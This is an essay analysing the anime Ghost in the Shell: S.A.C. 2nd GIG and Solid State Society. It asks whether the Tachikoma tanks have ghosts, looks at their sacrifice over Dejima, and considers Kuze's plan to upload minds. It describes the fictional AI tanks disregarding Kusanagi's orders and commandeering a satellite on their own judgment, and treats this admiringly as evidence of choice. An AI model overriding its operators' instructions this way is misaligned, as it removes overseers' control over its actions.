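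Hideo Kuze, the refugees' leader, wants to save them by moving their minds onto the net. Tazaki puts their number at three million. Kusanagi agrees as a last resort and orders the Tachikomas to find enough space there. According to Apple TV's synopsis of the episode, *Endless Gig*, the tanks "disregard these orders" and commandeer a satellite. They bring down the satellite, which houses their own AI, in the missile's path and stop the missile. As it falls they sing, and the members of Section 9 listen to what Jones describes as a haunting melody that sounds like a children's song.

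When the three tanks died for Batou in season one, backups of other Tachikomas still existed, with memories that all of them had once shared. In *2nd GIG*, a tank can lose its body while its mind keeps running in orbit. But because every mind is in the same place, the collision stops them all at once.

Accounts of the episode disagree about whether any of the Tachikomas' memories survived. Jones writes that each tank knew the mission would destroy all its memories. In other summaries, the tanks realise late that they have chosen their own satellite, carry on anyway, and save copies of their memories in the space they had gathered for the refugees. In both versions, the tanks know what they are doing by the end. The Tachikomas' return in the sequel film supports the version with the copies.

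Even if the Tachikomas had copies on the net, something may have died over Dejima. A copy would not be aboard the satellite when it hit the missile, and it would not remember the last moments of the song unless it kept receiving updates. The tanks also could not be sure that anyone would find the copies and run them again.

### The evidence for ghosts

The Tachikomas act without instructions, which is the simplest evidence against Togusa's view that they are just machines. In season one they decide for themselves that Batou needs help. Their decision in *2nd GIG* is more impressive because they reject an order. Kusanagi wants to save the refugees and has told the tanks to prepare for an untested transfer of minds. The tanks see that stopping the missile would serve her purpose better. To see this, they have to understand why she gave the order as well as the order itself.

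Kusanagi takes the possibility of a ghost seriously. After the first sacrifice, her one regret is that she never entered the tanks' AI to find out whether what they had acquired really was a ghost. She had done something similar with the film director's cyberbrain. Her regret shows that she no longer considered the answer obvious, though it doesn't prove that the tanks had ghosts.

In the finale of *2nd GIG*, Proto, an android who works for Section 9, tells the tanks, "I bet all of you have ghosts." He is only guessing, though some retellings present the line as an announcement that they do. Proto is an artificial mind himself and has worked with the tanks over the net, which might give him insight into how they think or just make him sympathetic. Jones is cautious about the line, but suggests that if Proto is right, the data in the tanks' memory banks had gradually separated into individual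 personalities and ghosts.

A sceptic can reply that somebody could have designed this loyalty into them. The manufacturer of a police tank would want it to protect its team and civilians. A machine that ranked human lives above its own survival, and sometimes above an order, could do everything the Tachikomas do in both finales without having a ghost. That ranking would easily favour three million people over a satellite. Asuda's program strengthens the objection because it shows that a designer can give the tanks a sense of attachment without their knowing where it came from. Their devotion to Batou could have a similar origin.

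But Kusanagi saw the tanks' independence as a fault and sent them back to the laboratory. That makes it less likely that the independence was designed deliberately, though it could still have been an engineering accident.

The season's human characters are a bigger problem for the sceptic. A computer virus called the Individual Eleven gives its victims political convictions and a belief in an essay that never existed. They commit murder and suicide for a cause someone else put in their heads, yet the other characters do not conclude that these people have no ghosts. So even if a programmer gave the Tachikomas their loyalty, that alone would not show they lack ghosts.

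Kuze catches the virus too but breaks free of it. Jones argues that choice freed him, and that in these 52 episodes only choice can set humans apart from machines. But he also writes that the Tachikomas chose to sacrifice their lives for their friends, which by his own test puts them with the humans.

Choice is still an indirect sign of a ghost, if a ghost means consciousness or a soul. The tanks' behaviour is good evidence that they have purposes and can revise their plans. Kusanagi had hoped to look inside them and learn whether there is any experience behind the behaviour, but she missed the chance.

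### Kuze's plan for life without bodies

Kuze has lived in an artificial body since childhood and has always felt that his mind and body did not match. He tells Kusanagi that he wanted to abandon his "crippled body" for the net. He wants the refugees to leave their bodies for the net too, partly to escape the missile and partly because he regards it as a higher stage of human life. Kusanagi asks him whether saving people's memories would save their ghosts, and whether those people could remain individuals.

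Kuze has reason to hesitate, because the refugees once told him that they could see his ghost in his artificial face. That was when he first thought spirit and body might be inseparable, and he began to feel like a human being made of flesh.

Tazaki reads the finale as a defence of embodied life. He argues that Oshii's films present a choice between keeping a body and becoming one with the net, and that Kuze comes close to repeating that choice. The Tachikomas reject Kuze's solution and save the refugees' physical lives. For Tazaki, they stand for another possibility, in which people stay permanently connected and keep exploring what it means to have a body.

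Tazaki also compares the tanks with the replicants, the artificial humans of *Blade Runner* (1982), whose leader spares the man sent to kill him. In both stories, a manufactured being shows more compassion than its makers expected. He also recognises a less flattering pattern, in which a minor character dies so that the main ones can live. The Tachikomas' deaths are moving, but they also let the writers save the human cast.

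Kamiyama's remarks to Oshii, in the conversation Fujimura recorded, support the emphasis on bodies. While making *2nd GIG*, Kamiyama was thinking about Yukio Mishima, the novelist who took up bodybuilding and later killed himself after calling for a military uprising. Kamiyama wondered whether changing the body also changes a person's thoughts, and with them the form of the ghost. If it does, Kuze's refugees might reach the net with all their memories and still not be quite the people who left Dejima.

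The tanks are odd defenders of embodied life, however, because their minds already run on a satellite, far from their bodies. If they put copies of themselves in the refugees' space, they carried out a version of Kuze's plan on themselves. They may also have rejected the plan for a practical reason, since the missile was coming and nobody knew whether the transfer would work. Tazaki's reading explains the ending's preference for bodies better than it explains the tanks' motives.

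### The return in *Solid State Society*

The television film *Solid State Society* (2006) takes place in 2034, two years after these events. Kusanagi has left Section 9, which now uses Uchikomas much as it used the Tachikomas before they learned from experience. Its engineers have tried and failed to reproduce the Tachikomas' advanced self-awareness.

Their failure weakens the idea that the tanks' character was a standard feature, since engineers should be able to reproduce one. It is not strong evidence for ghosts, though, because Asuda had developed the original chip alone and his successors may not have known enough to repeat his work.

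When Kusanagi reappears, the Tachikomas return too, at first as avatars in cyberspace with different markings and names such as Max, Musashi, Loki and Conan. The names come from Kusanagi's AI partners in Shirow's later manga *Man-Machine Interface*. They also tell the Tachikomas apart, who in season one had argued over which of them met Miki. The tanks then receive new bodies and rejoin Section 9 as full members.

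Tazaki explains such returns more through television than through computers. He borrows the philosopher Stanley Cavell's idea that a television series is always "to be continued" and argues that the Tachikomas embody this quality. Their technology gives the writers an unusually good excuse to bring them back.

The Tachikomas' return makes their second sacrifice smaller than it had seemed, but how much smaller depends on what they expected. If they thought the crash would destroy them completely, they gave up everything they had, and their survival was luck. If they had saved copies of themselves and trusted the copies to work, they took a serious risk with some hope of coming back.

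It also brings back the question Kusanagi asked Kuze. If the tanks in the film are the same ones that sang aboard the satellite, then saving their memories also saved whatever ghosts they had, and Kuze's plan might have worked for the refugees. If they are only copies that remember being those tanks, the originals died over Dejima and Section 9 now has their successors.
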